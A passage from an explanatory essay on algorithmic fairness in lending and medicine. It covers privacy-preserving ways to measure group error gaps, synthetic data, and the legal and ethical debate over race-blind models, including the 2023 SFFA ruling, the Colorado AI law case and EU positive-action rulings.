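where n is the number of people, m is the population share of the smallest combination of group and outcome (such as minority defaulters), and C grows as privacy gets stricter. Halving m quadruples this limit. That may be too pessimistic, since halving group 1 in the example above only doubles the error in its approval rate.

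Mozannar and colleagues also show how to train on such answers. As with randomly wrong labels, closing the reported gap completely would also close the true one, provided the model uses only the ordinary features. With limited data a developer can only get close, and the true gap that remains is larger than the reported one. They therefore train in two steps:

1. On half the data, fit a model that uses only the ordinary features and limit its equalized odds gap between the reported groups.
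2. On the other half, estimate the true error rates with the correction, then adjust decisions by reported group, much as Hardt and colleagues do, until the estimated gap is small.

On the income data that Liu and colleagues used, with sex as the protected attribute, the second step reduced the gap at every privacy level tested but also lowered accuracy, especially when privacy was strict. A bigger drawback is that it uses each new applicant's randomised answer to make the decision. Two applicants who are otherwise identical, including in their true group, can have different chances of approval because one of them happened to give a false answer. A developer who wants to use the attribute only in training has to stop after the first step.

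Mozannar and colleagues also consider lenders that let people decline to answer. A developer can still measure equalized odds correctly if the decision to answer depends only on a person's group and outcome. For example, it doesn't matter if women answer less often than men, but the measured gap may be wrong if wealthier women are less willing to answer than poorer women with the same repayment record.

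### Synthetic data

Under EU law, developers should try synthetic data before using real ethnicity data to look for bias. Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. A statistics office could train a generator on records that include ethnicity and give a bank artificial applicants to test its model on. The test would be useful only if the generator reproduced the real relationships among ethnicity, the other features and repayment. A bank that has never had ethnicity data can't build such a generator alone.

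Some recent generators are designed to remove that relationship. In *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) first train a generator on real records, including the protected attribute, and add noise to limit the influence of any one person. They then retrain it so that the other features reveal less about the attribute. Across four datasets with sex as the protected attribute, the error rate when predicting sex from the other features was 68% higher than in the real data. Models trained on the artificial records had an AUC about 10% lower. The results were almost the same without the privacy noise, so the noise caused little of this drop.

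A developer might use these records to train a fairer model. Testing a model on them would be misleading, as it would be with invented résumés, because the records leave out real differences between men and women.

Smaller groups cause difficulty here too. Hyrup and colleagues give both groups equal weight in training by using records from the smaller group more often. Each use reveals a little more about the person, so protecting the smaller group equally well takes more noise. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet write that researchers still need controlled access to real sensitive data to find out whether methods such as synthetic data work.

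## Should a model be blind on principle?

A person could accept everything Žliobaitė says about blind models and still want lenders to use them, because they believe that using race or sex to make decisions about people is wrong in itself, even if it makes the results more equal or the predictions more accurate.

### The case for blindness

The argument for a blind model starts with individual applicants. When the bank with money for 50 loans used group thresholds, it turned away 15 high scorers in group 0 and lent to 15 low scorers in group 1. Each of those high scorers could say that they would have got a loan if they had been in group 1. Telling them that approval rates are now equal doesn't address their complaint, because each of them applied as an individual.

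Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar argument in 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Did SFFA Ban?* (2024), quotes the majority's reasoning that "college admissions are zero-sum", so benefiting some applicants disadvantages the rest. Roberts also distinguished treating people differently for their skin colour from treating them differently for how well they play the violin.

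Defenders of blindness can also argue that accuracy doesn't justify using a protected attribute. American courts often use race-based tables of life expectancy and earnings to set damages. As a result, they award people of colour less than they would if those people were white, according to *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA*. The tables may describe real differences, but using them reduces an injured person's damages because of disadvantages that other members of the same group have suffered. Europe's Court of Justice took a similar view of sex in 2011, when it stopped insurers from using sex as a stand-in for life expectancy or driving behaviour (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024, *The Neutrality Fallacy*).

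Most defenders of blindness also reject equal group outcomes as a goal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), for example, criticises policies that "rebalance outcomes along racial lines". Someone with this view can agree that a blind algorithm doesn't control the gap between groups and still defend blindness, because they don't think a lender should try to control that gap.

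Žliobaitė accepts part of the principle, since she rules out models that fail the twin test. But unlike strict defenders of blindness, she would let a developer use race to build a model that doesn't take race as an input.

### Does the 2023 ruling forbid training with race?

The Court held that both universities had violated the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the ruling applies to government bodies and to private institutions that receive federal funds. So it doesn't directly bind a private lender that receives none, though it may influence how judges read other laws.

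Kohler-Hausmann argues that the majority in the Harvard case never defined what it was banning. The strictest reading would stop decision-makers from knowing an applicant's race. Feingold (2024) points out that the plaintiff asked for this in its complaint, but the ruling did not require it. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and universities may give them credit for the courage or determination they showed.

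A narrower reading of the principle bans using race as a reason for judging an individual. This rules out giving applicants extra points for their race and, by the same logic, setting a separate threshold for each racial group. It would allow a lender to use race in training but not in lending decisions, at least if the finished model doesn't reconstruct race from proxies.

A third reading would also ban race as a reason for choosing a policy. Kohler-Hausmann cites two terms from the economist Glenn Loury. A policy is "raceblind" if nobody uses race in carrying it out, and "race-indifferent" if nobody thinks about race when setting its goals. A training-only model is raceblind but not race-indifferent. The same is true of a tax audit model whose designers change what it predicts because they found a racial disparity.

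The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires race-indifference. The plaintiff's own lawyers suggested that Harvard could pursue diversity by dropping its preferences for the children of donors and alumni. Dropping them for that reason would not be race-indifferent. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the majority would probably allow such changes for now but could ban them in a later case.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, written before the ruling, the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that American law restricts particular uses of race, not all awareness of it. If an employer discovers that supervisors gave Black employees lower marks than equally productive colleagues, Kim thinks the employer can remove those marks from the training data, because white applicants were never entitled to benefit from them. But selecting a fixed percentage of each racial group is probably unlawful.

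Kim considers many training-only methods legally uncertain. Leaving race out of the finished model doesn't make it lawful, because a malicious developer could use race data to find the closest proxies for a group and then train a model to exclude its members. Developers face less legal risk if they have a reason beyond racial proportions. By that standard, correcting the inflated weight on education in the salary example is easier to defend than penalising any gap in approval rates.

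The US Justice Department now takes a stricter view. In April 2026 it joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law that requires reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The department argues that the law effectively makes developers use race, sex and religion "when building and using" models (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). Building a model includes training it. The department also objects that the law exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the court has suspended enforcement until it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It had not ruled by mid-November.

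The department and Žliobaitė both start from much the same premise, that developers need protected attributes to prevent disparities. Žliobaitė concludes that developers should use them, and the department that a state can't require developers to prevent the disparities. President Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability also rests on this premise. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's claim that such liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race. The Colorado case concerns what a state may require, so a victory for xAI wouldn't necessarily stop a company from choosing to train with race.

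### When equal treatment preserves disadvantage

Opponents of blindness argue that treating people alike isn't neutral if their circumstances differ. Kohler-Hausmann compares such treatment to a tax of the same amount for everyone. A $1,000 tax takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 1% of a $100,000 income. Anyone who calls this equal treatment has to explain why dollars matter more than shares of income. Kohler-Hausmann thinks defenders of blindness have to give a similar explanation about race.

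The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where it first recognised disparate impact, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes. The company required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs but had not shown that either predicted job performance. Black workers had attended inferior segregated schools, so the rule extended their disadvantage from school to work.

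A defender of blindness can reply that the way to address bad schools is to improve them, and that an employer who adjusts decisions by race may help a well-off member of one group at the expense of a poor member of the other. These are reasonable objections to equal selection rates, but weaker objections to correcting an error in the model. UMass' *Fair Machine Learning Post Affirmative Action* (2023) describes a biased loan system in which removing race increases the influence of postcode. Anyone who objects to race influencing decisions should object to that too. Žliobaitė's remedy corrects it and still passes the twin test.

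*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a harder case. Suppose racially biased teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students, so that a Black student whose letter rates 6 out of 10 does as well at college as a white student whose letter rates 7. A blind model must treat every 6 alike, which is the same problem that family histories cause in the colorectal cancer data. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect the pattern and adjust for it.

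This correction requires each applicant's race at the time of the decision, so it fails the twin test. Žliobaitė's remedy would leave the teachers' bias in place. A university could ignore the letters, but it would lose whatever useful information they contain. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a mortgage lender would struggle to make decisions without income or repayment history, even if those records are biased. Their own solution depends on having a fair measure of success at college, and they acknowledge that its legality isn't clear.

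### Are fairness corrections positive action?

EU law allows some measures to help disadvantaged groups, known as positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited them strictly. Weerts and colleagues describe three cases about hiring:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented. The court ruled that such a preference could not be automatic.
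- In *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a similar policy because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a university's policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

Separate thresholds for each group would probably fail these tests. A model that uses protected attributes only in training might also fail if it aims for equal approval rates, since Weerts and colleagues regard that aim as a hidden quota when the groups' qualification rates differ. An employer might be able to treat scores within 0.05 of each other as tied and favour the under-represented group, provided someone reviewed each case properly.

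But Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections are not positive action. A correction looks like a favour only if the original system was neutral, and they describe three ways it may not have been. The labels may be biased, as when past recruiters undervalued women. The model may be less accurate for one group. The choice of how to use the predictions can also favour some people over others. Austria's employment service gave less support to jobseekers with the worst prospects, while Sweden uses similar predictions to give them more.

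The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. In 2023 the institute answered that the adjustment would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act.

The argument is persuasive when there is independent evidence of an error. Without that evidence, as in the salary example, a developer can't tell how much of a gap is bias, and equalising approval rates removes the whole gap. Weerts and colleagues accept that such a correction can go too far and become positive action.

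### Should medical formulas include race?

In medicine, many people who want to reduce racial inequality oppose using race. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that formulas that use race as a proxy for biology have led to unjust and harmful treatment. One such formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in reaching the transplant waiting list, according to *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026). In 2021, an American task force recommended removing race from the calculation.

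Critics also worry that these formulas mislead doctors. Weerts and colleagues note that doctors often attribute a correlation between race and illness to biology when the causes are social, and that including race in a formula reinforces this belief.

The economist Manski (2022) replies in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* that leaving race out harms patients of all races. More information about a patient can improve the choice of treatment and, if the predictions are accurate, can't make it worse. Under the blind diabetes model, for example, some Asian patients were advised against a worthwhile test and some white patients were advised to have an unnecessary one.

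In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) repeats an argument he made with John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani in 2023, that prediction requires only a correlation. So for him it doesn't matter whether race is biological or social, or whether it causes the illness. Doctors already ask whether a patient's relatives have had breast cancer without knowing how much of the link is genetic. Manski quotes an objection by Andrew Briggs that race differs from other facts about a patient because it stands in for so many social and economic conditions.

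The two sides partly agree. Manski accepts that better data on patients' DNA and environments could make race unnecessary. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues want doctors to consider social and environmental factors directly. They disagree about what doctors should do until they have such data.

Manski's reply is incomplete. He assumes that the predictions are accurate, which critics dispute for the kidney formula, and that doctors use them only to choose the best care for each patient. His argument leaves out the harm done if a formula also encourages doctors to stereotype patients in other decisions. He acknowledges that evidence of such behaviour might justify removing race, but there has been little research on it.

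The argument also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, which is false for donor organs. *Predictably unequal* (2020) draws an ethical distinction between using race to decide who gets a scarce organ and using it to help a patient decide whether to take a statin. The case for including race is much stronger for the statin decision.

### The dangers of keeping records

Some objections apply even if the developer would use the data well. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) warn that thieves could steal the data, that organisations could use it for other purposes, and that collecting it could itself have a chilling effect. They found the arguments for and against collection roughly balanced.

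A developer can train on protected attributes without keeping readable records that could be stolen. It can use encrypted attributes that applicants split between the developer and a regulator, or delete the data after training.

New uses of the data are harder to prevent. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied the army with counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. The government sent about 120,000 people to camps. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records that year. In 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington, DC, area, as William Seltzer and Margo Anderson documented in 2007.

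This history shows the limits of two common safeguards. Totals hide individuals but can still reveal where a group lives, and a legislature can repeal a promise of confidentiality. Splitting the data between two parties doesn't help if a government can order both to hand over their parts. Deleting the data works better, and randomising answers offers some protection. Refusing to collect race doesn't fully protect people either, since a government can estimate it from names and addresses.

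People who distrust a lender may not apply if it asks about their race. Making the question voluntary respects their choice but leaves the data incomplete.

The categories may also fit people badly, and no single classification suits every purpose. Weerts and colleagues give the example of psychosis, for which self-identified race is a known risk factor. The cause appears to be people's experience of discrimination, so a category based on appearance could miss it. In an audit of recruiters, however, an applicant's appearance may matter more than how they identify. Letting people choose their own category, or several, avoids assigning them to one they reject, but it produces smaller groups with less reliable results.

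### What each objection rules out

The table shows which uses of race each objection would forbid.

| Objection | In decisions | Only in training | Only in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race should not change how a lender treats an individual | Yes | Only if the model reconstructs race | No |
| Developers should not aim for equal group outcomes | If that is the aim | If that is the aim | No |
| Race in medical formulas misleads doctors | Yes | Probably not, if doctors never see it | No |
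| Nobody should hold the records | Yes | Yes, unless the data stay unreadable | Yes, unless the data stay unreadable |

The first two objections challenge the reasons for controlling the gap between groups, and the other two concern the harm that using or collecting the data may do. None of them disputes Žliobaitė's claim that a blind algorithm can't control the gap. Even someone who cares only about intentional discrimination has a reason to allow testing for a gap, since a gap can be a sign of such discrimination.
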